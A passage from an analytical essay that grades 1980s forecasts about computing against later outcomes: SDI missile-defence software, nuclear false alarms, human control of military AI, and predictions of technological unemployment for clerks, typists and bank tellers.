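Israel's defences have a much better record. The Israeli military says that Iron Dome, in service since 2011, stops about 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. When Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, Israeli officials reported a success rate of about 86 per cent. Frequent attacks have given engineers the many chances to find and correct faults that Parnas said they needed. The results show that, after such practice, software can direct a defence against large salvos. A defence that lets through one missile in seven can be very useful against conventional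 warheads, but the same failure rate could be disastrous against nuclear ones.

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, intended for a small attack from a country such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in a little over half of about twenty tests and have never been used in combat. Commanders would fire several at each warhead. If each had a 55 per cent chance of hitting and failures were independent, at least one of four would hit 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴), but a decoy that diverted one interceptor might well divert all four.

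In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country that would include interceptors in space. He said it would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ended in January 2029. No space-based interceptors are publicly known to be in service. Companies now run networks of thousands of satellites, so the size of the network is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 1985. However, those companies can find and fix faults during ordinary service, while a missile shield would face its first full-scale attack without having had that chance.

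### False alarms and the decision to launch

Other computer scientists worried more about an accidental nuclear war than about missile defence. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Finn and DuPont describe how its members debated whether to object to military computing on moral grounds or only on technical ones. Its leaders mostly chose technical arguments, and an early public statement warned that a computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war.

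Three of the group's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, made its best-known case against Strategic Computing in an assessment reprinted by *Computers and People* (1985). DARPA had offered AI as a way to cope with unpredictable battles. The three replied that every computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately to only a limited range of situations, so unpredictability was a reason to keep such systems away from decisions with potentially devastating consequences. They also feared that faster weapons would create pressure to automate the decision to launch, and that talk of intelligent machines would give officials and the public false confidence.

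False alarms in 1979 and 1980 made these fears reasonable. On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than a dollar replaced zeros with 2s in the count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and the fault recurred three days later.

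A Soviet false alarm became public only in the 1990s. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but he recognised a situation that the system's designers had not foreseen.

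Doubting a warning is usually sensible because real attacks are so unlikely. Suppose a warning system falsely reports a large attack once every two years, while the chance of a real one is 1 in 1,000 each year. The system would give 500 false reports for every true one, so a machine that launched on the first report would almost certainly start a war by mistake.

The Soviet Union nevertheless partly automated its nuclear launch procedure. Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, was designed to allow retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. If leaders had switched it on, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. Its designers left the launch itself to people. Russia is believed to have kept the system.

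Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar policy into law in December 2024. Neither the policy nor the law bars AI from warning and analysis, and a president with only minutes to decide would depend heavily on computer output.

### Human control, spoken and written

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance.

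A second understanding, from November 2026, covers more, but less of it is in writing. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced it after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke described in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), contained only the broader principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

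Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as "major" and what counts as involvement. If a missile defence system has 40 seconds to act, a person's only involvement might be switching it on beforehand.

### Grading both sides

The claims that nobody could build SDI's software and that nobody could trust it need different grades. The date for the claim about building it has passed, but settling whether anyone could trust it would require a finished system.

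| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnas: research will not make the SDI software possible | 2005 | Nobody had built it | Right |
| Parnas: nobody could trust the software | No date | The system never existed | Cannot be graded |
| Parnas: expert systems will not provide reliable battle management | No date | Missile defences rely mainly on other methods | Right |
| Eastport Study Group: the software is feasible within several years | Early 1990s | Nobody tried to build the full system | Cannot be graded |
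| Eastport Study Group: a defence could deny a Soviet planner confidence in an attack | 2010 | No defence on that scale by December 2026 | Wrong |
| SDI's managers: a first phase on the ground and in space | 2000 | Ground interceptors from 2004, in tens instead of thousands; none in space | Partly right |
| Office of Technology Assessment: a significant chance of catastrophic failure in first use | No date | The system never existed | Cannot be graded |
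| DARPA: almost complete reliance on automation | No date | Computers track and assign targets, but people usually authorise firing | Partly right |
| Ornstein and co-authors: computers will act inappropriately in unforeseen situations | No date | Patriot in 1991 and 2003 | Right |
| Ornstein and co-authors: pressure to automate launch decisions | No date | Perimeter automates some steps, but people keep the final decision | Partly right |
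| CPSR: a computer failure could start a nuclear war | No date | Serious false alarms, but no war | Cannot be graded |

Parnas's first grade and the Eastport panel's "wrong" both reflect the fact that no such defence existed by the due date. Neither grade settles their argument about software, because politics and cost ended SDI before anyone tried to write the complete program. The panel's forecast also depended on a decision to deploy, which no president made, so its grade is the least certain in the table. The forecast's delay ratio is at least 41/25, or 1.6. The ground-based part of the first phase has a ratio of about 1.3, counted from the 1988 report, but the interceptors that arrived in 2004 were meant for a far smaller attack than SDI had planned for.

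## Forecasts of mass unemployment

Forecasts about jobs can be tested much better than those about the missile shield, because computers did spread through offices and factories. Nobody built the shield, so much of the argument about it can't be settled. The economist Wassily Leontief and the consultant Gail Schwartz expected mass unemployment from automation that was already under way. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International in California, had in mind future machines that could do any job. Forty years of fairly low unemployment count heavily against Leontief's and Schwartz's forecasts but much less against Nilsson's, because the machines he had in mind had not arrived.

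### Nilsson's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. Most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present job, so he thought they should welcome this. His argument had four steps:

1. AI will eventually be able to do any job that a person can do.
2. It will be cheap.
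3. Producers will replace labour wherever machines cost less.
4. Wages will therefore become a small part of total income.

Nilsson rejected the common objection that there will always be more work because people always want more. He argued that machines could do the extra work too. He repeated this in his reply to the readers' letters that *AI Magazine* printed as *AI's Impact on Employment* (1985), writing that technology would ultimately provide whatever goods and services people decided they needed, with little human help.

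The objection that some services cannot be automated is more serious. Nilsson's argument allowed some jobs to remain, as long as they were too few to provide most people's income. But labour's share of income depends on what people spend their money on, as well as on how many tasks machines can do. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on manufactured goods and $50 on care. If machines cut the price of the goods by 90 per cent and the household buys the same amounts, it spends $5 on goods and $50 on care, so care rises from half of its spending to 91 per cent. If only people can provide care, labour's share goes up, even though machines do more of the work. Nilsson's conclusion therefore requires AI to do nearly everything that people want to pay for.

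Nilsson thought people feared automation because they depended on jobs for income and for a rewarding use of their time. If society solved those two problems, he wrote, people would welcome unemployment. He expected institutions to need one or two generations to adapt. He reported that many AI scientists expected machines to match human mental abilities within 20 to 50 years, which puts the latest date for his first premise at 2034.

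Some of the letters were hostile. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, despite fifty years of automation since the last reduction in the working week. He expected both employment and unemployment to continue, with painful losses for the workers machines displaced. Joop Schopman of Utrecht doubted that AI would ever fully compete with people but still expected enormous unemployment, because industry's efficiency would grow faster than people's needs.

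### Leontief's horses

Leontief won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output models, which use tables of how much each industry buys from the others to calculate the labour that a given output needs. In 1983 he forecast massive unemployment over the next 30 to 40 years. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers with farm horses, whose role in agriculture had shrunk until tractors replaced them all. In a fuller version from an April 1983 newsletter, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he wrote that a farmer could not keep his horses by feeding them fewer oats, so he got rid of them, and that this caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote".

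The point about oats is the strongest part of the comparison between workers and horses. Workers who compete with a machine can usually accept lower pay, but a horse costs a certain amount to feed. Once its work is worth less than its feed, its owner loses money by keeping it. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Leontief, who did not want to stop automation, argued in Scientific American's *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982) that shorter working weeks had absorbed its effects in the past, but that this trend had stalled. The factory working week had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to a little under 42 by the mid-1940s, but had hardly fallen since. His example was a prosperous Iowa farm family that earned little more in wages than it had fifty years earlier, yet lived much better on the income from its machinery. Conversable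 Economist objects that about 90 per cent of the family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime. Their departure shows that the change was far from painless, but also that the economy had found other work for most of a very large group of displaced people.

Schwartz was more specific than Leontief, forecasting that at least 20 per cent of workers would be unemployed within a generation.

### The Austrian simulation

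Leontief also reported a simulation of Austria in which unemployment rose from 2 to 10 per cent by 1990 unless the working week became shorter. The figures match those in *Microelectronics and Unemployment in Austria* (Dell'Mour, Fleissner and Sint, 1982), which is almost certainly the work he meant.

Dell'Mour and his co-authors combined an input-output model with a model of demand. For each industry they estimated the share of workers whose jobs a new technology could affect (*s*), how many times as productive it made them (*p*), and how far it had spread on a scale from 0 to 1 (*v*). The labour needed per unit of output fell by *s* × *v* × (1 − 1/*p*). If word processors could affect 40 per cent of an industry's staff, doubled their productivity and had spread halfway, the industry would need 10 per cent less labour for the same output (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5).

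In the version with a 40-hour week and imported equipment, higher productivity would remove about 202,000 jobs by 1990, while changes in demand would add only 38,000. Unemployment would be 386,000, with microelectronics accounting for 166,000. But a 5 per cent increase in exports would reduce unemployment by 133,000, so a fairly small error about trade could offset most of the technology's effect. In another version, with a shorter week and most of the equipment made in Austria, microelectronics would add nothing to unemployment. The researchers called their productivity figures very rough. Some came from a survey of 200 firms and others from international sources, especially trade union institutes.

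*Arbeitsmarktdaten*, from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO), puts registered unemployment at 1.9 per cent in 1980, 4.8 per cent in 1985 and 5.4 per cent in 1990. The model had projected more than 10 per cent for 1985 if the working week stayed the same, and about 7 per cent if it was shortened. In 1990, 165,800 people were registered as unemployed, 43 per cent of the number forecast.

The forecast depended on the working week staying at 40 hours. The legal limit has been 40 hours since 1975, according to Arbeiterkammer Wien, the Viennese chamber of labour, but unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry. One agreement, published by the industry body Die Lebensmittel (1985), shortened the week from 1 January 1986. Eurofound's *Moves towards greater working time flexibility* gives the average agreed week in the 1990s as 38.5 hours. The condition therefore largely held in 1985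 but had partly failed by 1990.

Austria had 2.93 million employees in 1990. Doing the same work in 40-hour weeks instead of 38.5-hour ones would have taken roughly 110,000 fewer people. That is only half of the 220,000 by which the forecast was too high, and this estimate assumes that every employee had the shorter week and that employers hired people to cover all the lost hours. The number of employees also grew by 166,000 between 1985 and 1990, as more women took paid work.

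The researchers' less dramatic forecast, that no realistic policy would return unemployment to 1970s levels, was more accurate. Austria's registered rate has stayed well above those levels. It peaked at 9.9 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and WKO reports 7.4 per cent for 2025. The European Union's definition gives lower figures, which never exceed 6.5 per cent in the DBnomics series.

### Simon and Albus

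Herbert Simon, who like Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics, expected people to keep their jobs. He relied on comparative advantage, the theory that two parties gain from dividing up work even if one is better at everything. A machine might make 100 parts or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person could make 1 part or write 5 reports. Each report then means one fewer part if the machine writes it, but only a fifth of a part fewer if the person does. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to write reports and the machine to make parts.

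Simon admitted that the theory does not guarantee a wage above subsistence. If an hour of the machine costs $1, each of its 100 reports costs one cent, and the person's five reports are worth five cents an hour. The person could still find work at that wage but could not live on it. Leontief's horses were in the same position. Simon's theory and Nilsson's argument are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about how cheap and plentiful the machines will become.

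James Albus, who led robotics research at the US National Bureau of Standards, thought there would always be plenty of useful work to do. He expected the difficulty to be distributing the income that robots produced, and he proposed a public investment fund that would pay dividends to every citizen. He worried more about producing too little than about running out of jobs. According to one of the letters to *AI Magazine*, Nilsson had approvingly quoted Albus as saying that war was inevitable unless affluence kept up with population.

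### The American record

The United States is a clearer test of Leontief's reasoning than Austria, because its working week hardly shortened. The latest figures below for work and hours come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

| Measure | 1983 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 9.6% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Adults in work | 57.9% | 59.3% (November 2026) |
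| Adults working or looking for work | 64.0% | 61.8% (November 2026) |
| Average private-sector week | About 35 hours | 34.4 hours (November 2026) |
| Labour's share of business income, excluding farms | About 62% | About 54% (late 2025) |
| Inequality of household income (Gini index, 0 to 1) | 0.41 | About 0.49 (2023) |

Starting the comparison in 1983 makes the fall in unemployment look larger, because the rate was above 10 per cent at the beginning of that year. But the rate in 2026 was also lower than the 1979 average of 5.8 per cent, from before the recessions of the early 1980s. In 2023, the last year covered by Leontief's forecast, it averaged 3.6 per cent.

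The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it misses a decline in men's participation in the labour force. About 94 per cent of men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1983, but only about 89 per cent were in the mid-2020s. The share who had jobs was about 86 per cent in both 1983 and 2023, although 1983 was a bad year for jobs and 2023 a very good one. Factory automation is a plausible part of the explanation, along with imports, disability and prison records. Participation among women of the same ages rose from about 67 to 78 per cent. Much of the fall in participation among all adults since 2000 is due to an ageing population.

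Income data support the pessimists better than employment data do. Labour's share of income fell by about eight percentage points, mostly after 2000, though economists still dispute how much of the fall came from automation rather than foreign competition, dominant companies or changes in accounting. Pay also became more unequal. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calculates that between 1979 and 2023 pay rose by about 180 per cent after inflation for the top 1 per cent of earners and about 44 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. Conversable Economist likewise notes that inequality rose steadily while unemployment did not. It adds that Leontief left out the new goods and industries that technology creates, considering only how it makes existing goods more cheaply. His model could not include new industries because it started with a table of existing ones.

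| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief: massive unemployment | 2013–2023 | 3.6% in the US in 2023 | Wrong |
| Leontief: labour becomes less important in production | No date | Labour's share down, but still above half | Partly right |
| Austrian model: about 10% unemployed if the week stays at 40 hours | 1990 | 5.4%, with a slightly shorter week | Partly right |
| Schwartz: 20% or more unemployed | About 2013 | US rate peaked at 14.8%, in April 2020 | Wrong |
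| Simon: people keep their jobs | No date | A larger share of US adults in work than in 1983 | Right |
| Albus: the problem is distribution, not a lack of work | No date | Plenty of jobs, more inequality | Right |
| Drager: employment and unemployment both go on | No date | They did | Right |
| Nilsson: wages become a small part of income | 2034 | Still above half | Not yet due |
| Nilsson: institutions need one or two generations to adapt | About 2044 | No country has separated most income from work | Not yet due |

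If a generation is 30 years, Schwartz's delay ratio is at least 1.4. Leontief's is only 1.1 so far, because he allowed so much time. If mass unemployment arrived in 2033, his ratio would be 1.25, much better than the ratio for DARPA's self-driving scout.

Simon gets a good grade for the outcome, but the period did not test his argument from comparative advantage. That argument matters when machines are better than people at everything, and between 1983 and 2023 there were many jobs that no machine could do at all. Albus's grade also needs a qualification, because he was thinking of the owners of robots, and much of the increase in inequality came from differences in pay between workers.

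### Is Nilsson's premise becoming true?

Nilsson's first premise was false for about forty years. Decades after his article, he restated the argument more gloomily in *The Future of Work*. He now expected continuing structural unemployment, especially among people with little education. He accepted that automation would create new jobs but thought machines could do many of those too, and wrote that "this time really is different". People had been saying that since at least the 1920s, and Leontief had given much the same reason in 1982, when he argued that machines were beginning to replace the human nervous system instead of muscle.

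By late 2026 the premise was no longer obviously false for work on a computer, since AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of American businesses used AI, as did more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

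The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

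The 19 per cent figure compares two groups and is not the share of young workers whom employers dismissed. Slower hiring seems to explain most of it. A Chinese commentary, 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), lists the study's own caveats. The gap narrows after controlling for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work. In the study's November 2025 version, the result held without technology firms or jobs that people could do from home, which weakens the explanations based on overhiring and remote work but not the one about interest rates.

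Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the government's household survey and did not find it. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. A wider measure, which included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, was almost two percentage points higher but showed no significant increase either. Both studies could be right, because a young person who cannot get a programming job may take a different one, which would widen the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment.

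The US employment figures for November 2026 are hard to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs and that unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Even if all of those million people were counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6 per cent. Health care, construction and manufacturing were still adding jobs, with manufacturing helped by investment in AI itself.

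The premise is therefore becoming true for part of the economy, but much spending still goes on work that AI cannot yet do. If Nilsson's argument were starting to apply more widely, pay should fall as well as hiring, because people would be competing with ever cheaper machines. Real pay did fall in the year to November 2026, when wages rose 3 per cent and prices rose 3.7 per cent, but a burst of inflation can cause that without AI. In the 2025 payroll data, exposed occupations had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay.

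## Forecasts for clerks, secretaries and factory workers

Forecasts for single occupations are a much better test than the national unemployment rate of whether a forecaster understood what computers would do to a particular job. In the early 1980s, several groups of American researchers made such forecasts for clerks, secretaries, typists and bank tellers. Clerical workers were the largest occupational group in the United States. They held about one job in five in 1980, up from one in ten in 1940, and nearly 80 per cent of them were women.

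Hunt and Hunt (1986), two economists at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre in Michigan, compared the rival forecasts while they were still new. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, they set out each forecaster's assumptions, criticised them and made a forecast of their own.

### Leontief and Duchin's model

In 1984 Leontief and Faye Duchin, his colleague at New York University, published forecasts to the year 2000 from an input-output model. To see how such a model works, suppose an economy has two industries, office services and computers, and customers want $90 million of office services and $40 million of computers a year. Each dollar of office services takes 10 cents' worth of computers to produce, and each dollar of computers takes 20 cents' worth of office services. The office industry then has to produce $100 million (90 for customers and 10 for the computer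 industry), and the computer industry has to produce $50 million (40 for customers and 10 for the office industry). If the office industry needs ten workers for every million dollars of output and the computer industry needs six, the economy employs 1,300 people.

When the offices automate, they use 20 cents' worth of computers per dollar of output instead of 10, and eight workers per million dollars instead of ten. Solving the same two equations gives outputs of about $102 million and $60 million, and total employment of 1,179. The offices use a fifth less labour per unit of output, but total employment falls by only 9 per cent because the computer makers hire more people.

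Leontief and Duchin projected employment across the whole American economy in four scenarios. In the first, technology stayed as it was in 1980. Businesses adopted computers, robots and electronic office equipment slowly in the second and quickly in the third. All three scenarios required more workers than the country was likely to have, so the fourth kept the fast automation but reduced demand until the number of jobs matched the likely labour force.

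They calculated that intensive automation would save about 10 per cent of the labour needed to produce the same goods. They projected a much greater effect on clerical work. In the fourth scenario, clerical workers would fall from 16.8 per cent of all workers in 1982 to 12.4 per cent in 1995 and about 11 per cent in 2000.

Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy could adjust. The Office of Technology Assessment described this condition as a workforce able to meet the changing demand for different occupations and industries (*Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, 1984). This conclusion was far milder than Leontief's comparison of workers with horses a year earlier. But the fourth scenario is weak evidence for it, because Leontief and Duchin set demand at the level that would employ everybody.

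Leontief and Duchin allowed only computer-based machines to raise productivity, so in their model any industry that could not use them had to hire in step with demand. On their figures, the number of farmers and farm workers would rise by 46 per cent between 1982 and 1995. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that nobody expected this. The number of hired farm workers fell by 31 per cent between 1984 and 1995.

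### Roessner, Drennan and the government

David Roessner of Georgia Tech used what the Office of Technology Assessment called the engineering approach, which judges, task by task, how far a machine could replace a person. His team of ten studied only banking and insurance. They broke each clerical job into six functions, such as input, processing and communication. They polled eight experts from each industry and estimated how much of its 1980 working time each job would still need.

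The result depended on two technologies. The team expected optical scanners and voice recognition to be widely used by 1992, which would end most typing of data and text. It expected artificial intelligence to follow, with "self-generating" software by 1998.

| Clerical jobs | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, if productivity never improved | 1,100,000 | 1,551,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Banking, share of that labour saved | 0% | 19% | 59% |
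| Banking, forecast | 1,100,000 | 1,261,000 | 824,000 |
| Insurance, forecast | 924,000 | 919,000 | 568,000 |

Roessner's team assumed that demand would grow in a straight line while labour savings accelerated, so employment would inevitably start to fall at some point. They forecast a 31 per cent drop across the two industries over twenty years.

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University forecast employment in six office industries, including banking, insurance and business services. Assuming that the trends of the 1970s would resume after the recession, he predicted that total employment in the six would grow by 45 per cent between 1978 and 1990, and clerical employment by 34 per cent. In a second version he added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which reduced forecast clerical growth to 25 per cent.

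The official forecast came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the US Department of Labor. Its economists forecast employment in each industry and multiplied it by the industry's staffing ratios, the share of its workers in each occupation. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) published the results for 1982 to 1995. Hunt and Hunt broke down the clerical forecast. If clerical jobs had kept pace with all jobs, they would have grown by 28.1 per cent. Clerks worked in industries that the bureau expected to grow quickly, which added 1.6 percentage points, but expected falls in staffing ratios subtracted 3.1. That left growth of 26.5 per cent, after rounding.

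These figures leave out the self-employed. In the bureau's published table, which includes them, clerical jobs grow by 26 per cent and all jobs by 25, so the bureau was forecasting about average growth for clerical work. Within the clerical group, it expected secretaries and bank tellers to increase by 30 per cent and typists by almost 16, while data entry workers decreased by 11 per cent. Silvestri and his co-authors seem inconsistent about typists. Their article's summary describes typists as "apt to decline due to word processors", but the main text forecasts slower growth.

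### Hunt and Hunt's objections

Hunt and Hunt thought the official forecast was cautious but sensible, and that those by Roessner and by Leontief and Duchin were far too gloomy. Their main economic objection was that the forecasters assumed computers would change how offices worked but not what customers bought. Leontief and Duchin took their demand figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Roessner and Drennan extended past trends. But if a computer makes an insurance policy cheaper to handle, the insurer can lower its price and sell more policies, or offer kinds of policy that used to cost too much to administer. Either would bring back some of the clerical work.

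Easier redrafting also created new work. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to type and, on a typewriter, another 30 to retype after corrections. On a word processor, each set of corrections takes five minutes. If the manager corrects the report once, the typist saves 25 minutes, but if the manager corrects it six times, the job takes an hour, as before. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that good management would prevent this extra redrafting.

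Leontief and Duchin had also assumed that a word processor would save 80 per cent of a typist's time. Hunt and Hunt called this a 500 per cent gain in productivity and traced it to an unsigned 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*. (The gain is actually 400 per cent, because a typist who does the same work in a fifth of the time produces five times as much.) Leontief and Duchin also cited other studies, with savings of up to 50 per cent in a Wall Street law firm and 20 per cent in a research organisation, but did not explain why they preferred the highest figure.

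The forecast depended heavily on how much labour each word processor was assumed to save. Leontief and Duchin expected 70 per cent of typists to have one by 1990. If each machine saved 80 per cent of a typist's labour, the saving across all typists would be 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8), but if each saved 20 per cent, it would be only 14 per cent. They assumed that secretaries spent about 39 per cent of their time typing, so the saving for secretaries would be 22 per cent or 5 per cent.

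Roessner's figures had a different weakness in that they varied too little between jobs. His team expected every clerical job in banking, from mail handler to secretary, to lose between 53 and 61 per cent of its labour by 2000, but changes in the 1970s had been very uneven. Between 1970 and 1978 the share of computer operators in banks more than doubled, while the share of telephone operators fell by 60 per cent. Hunt and Hunt also thought it unwise to base policy on forecasts of artificial intelligence, which had been "kicking around research labs since the 1950s".

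Past employment data supported Hunt and Hunt. In a shorter version of the study, they broke down the 4 million clerical jobs that the United States added between 1972 and 1982. About 3 million came from general economic growth and 600,000 from the rapid growth of industries with many clerks. Up to 450,000 came from rising staffing ratios, as the average industry employed slightly more clerks for its size during the first wave of office computers. Finance, which had bought the most computers, was an exception, but its clerical employment still rose.

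They themselves forecast that clerical jobs would grow at an average to slightly below-average rate over the next decade. Back-office jobs would grow much more slowly than average, and the number of secretaries would "definitely increase". They said the future of bank tellers was unclear.

### The count in 1995 and 2000

The bureau changed its list of occupations soon after 1982, which makes these forecasts harder to compare with later figures. The official number of secretaries rose from 2.4 million in 1982 to 3.05 million in 1984, much faster than offices could have hired them. The table therefore measures actual growth from 1984, on a consistent list. The new list also moved cashiers from clerical work to sales, but the table still counts them in the clerical row. Because the forecast and actual periods differ, each occupation's growth is best compared with the growth of all jobs in the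 same column.

| Occupation | Bureau's forecast, 1982–95 | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Actual, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +28% | +34% | +22% |
| All clerical, with cashiers | +27% | −1% | +24% |
| Secretaries | +30% | −7%, including typists | +12% |
| Typists | +16% | Included with secretaries | −28% |
| Bank tellers | +30% | −18% | +10% |
| Cashiers | +48% | +39% | +53% |
| Data entry workers | −11% | No separate figure | +12% |
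| Computer operators | +76% | No separate figure | +11% |

The bureau and Hunt and Hunt were right about clerical work as a whole. Without cashiers, it grew by 20.5 per cent, against 21.8 per cent for all jobs. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, report that clerical jobs grew by 15.8 per cent between 1988 and 2000, against 21.7 per cent for all jobs. Clerical growth was well below average by then, but the decade that Hunt and Hunt had in mind had ended.

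The bureau did much worse on single occupations, whose errors partly cancelled out in the totals. It forecast the wrong direction of change for typists and data entry workers. Its next projection, from 1984, was close for secretaries, at 10.5 per cent against an actual 11.6, but still showed a slight rise in the number of typists. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, acknowledged that the bureau's analysts had underestimated how far industries would reduce their use of typists. Alpert and Auyer likewise found that changes in staffing ratios caused more error than the industry forecasts did.

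The more pessimistic forecast for secretaries, stenographers and typists was closer. The bureau's 1982 forecast implied growth of 23 per cent in their combined number, while Leontief and Duchin forecast a fall of 7 per cent. Employers reported almost the same total in 1995 as in 1984.

In the government's household survey, the number of secretaries fell from 3.9 million in 1983 to 3.4 million in 1995 and 2.6 million in 2000, although the employer-based count was still rising in 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1995) explained that the employer surveys count a person with two jobs twice, while the household survey counts that person once, but that can hardly explain why one count fell while the other rose. A likelier reason is that many secretaries began to call themselves administrative assistants while their employers kept them in the old category. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of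 7 per cent lies between the two counts, so it gets a good grade. Their reasoning was less accurate. They expected typists to type faster, but managers and professionals took over much of the typing once they had their own computers.

### How a wrong forecast can come to look right

In 2023 American employers had about 18.5 million office and administrative support workers, or 12 per cent of all jobs. That is close to the 11 per cent Leontief and Duchin forecast for 2000, so their forecast might look right but two decades early.

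Most of the resemblance comes from further changes in how occupations are grouped. Leontief and Duchin's clerical group included cashiers, stock clerks and teachers' aides, all of whom now belong to other groups. Including them brings the 2023 total to about 26 million, or 17 per cent of jobs. On the same basis, the share was about 20 per cent in 1984, 21 per cent in 1995 and 20 per cent in 2000. Clerical work has declined since 2000, and the number of typists has fallen to about 40,000, but the group's share has stayed well above 11 per cent.

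Bank tellers are a better case for the pessimists, because the definition of the job has hardly changed. Leontief and Duchin forecast 404,000 tellers in 1995, but there were 545,000. Roessner's figures imply about 290,000 tellers in 2000, but there were 555,000. The number reached about 600,000 around 2008, then fell below 404,000 around 2020 and to about 350,000 in 2023. Leontief and Duchin's forecast came true with a delay ratio of about 3.3, but Roessner's still had not come true in 2023.

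The cash machine, which both had expected to replace tellers, reduced the number each branch needed. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent, partly because states and Congress had relaxed the rules on where banks could operate. On these figures, the total number of urban tellers fell by only about 7 per cent. Hunt and Hunt had said the models left out this effect of lower costs on demand. The remaining tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

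The fall in teller numbers after 2008 had another cause. Customers began to pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, so they had less reason to visit a branch, and banks closed thousands of branches. A banking app can replace the whole visit, rather than just one of the teller's tasks as a cash machine does. The forecasters of 1984 were right that there would eventually be fewer tellers but wrong about the cause, and a grader who looked only at the total in 2020 would miss that error.

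### Programmers and kitchen workers

Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger of Stanford University disagreed with the many American politicians who in 1983 expected high technology to provide new jobs. Using government projections, they wrote that the country would gain about 150,000 jobs for computer programmers during the 1980s but about 800,000 for fast-food workers and kitchen helpers.

They argued that a fast-growing occupation can add fewer jobs than a larger one that grows slowly. In the bureau's 1982 forecast, programming would grow by 77 per cent by 1995 and general office work by only 30 per cent. But there were 266,000 programmers and 2.3 million general office clerks, so the forecast implied about 205,000 new jobs for programmers and nearly 700,000 for clerks.

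Changes in the job list prevent an exact test for 1990, but the consistent figures for 1984 to 1995 support Levin and Rumberger. The number of programmers rose by 119,000, while the number of food preparation workers, short-order and fast-food cooks, and counter staff rose by 908,000. That is almost eight new food jobs for each new programming job, compared with the forecast of about five.

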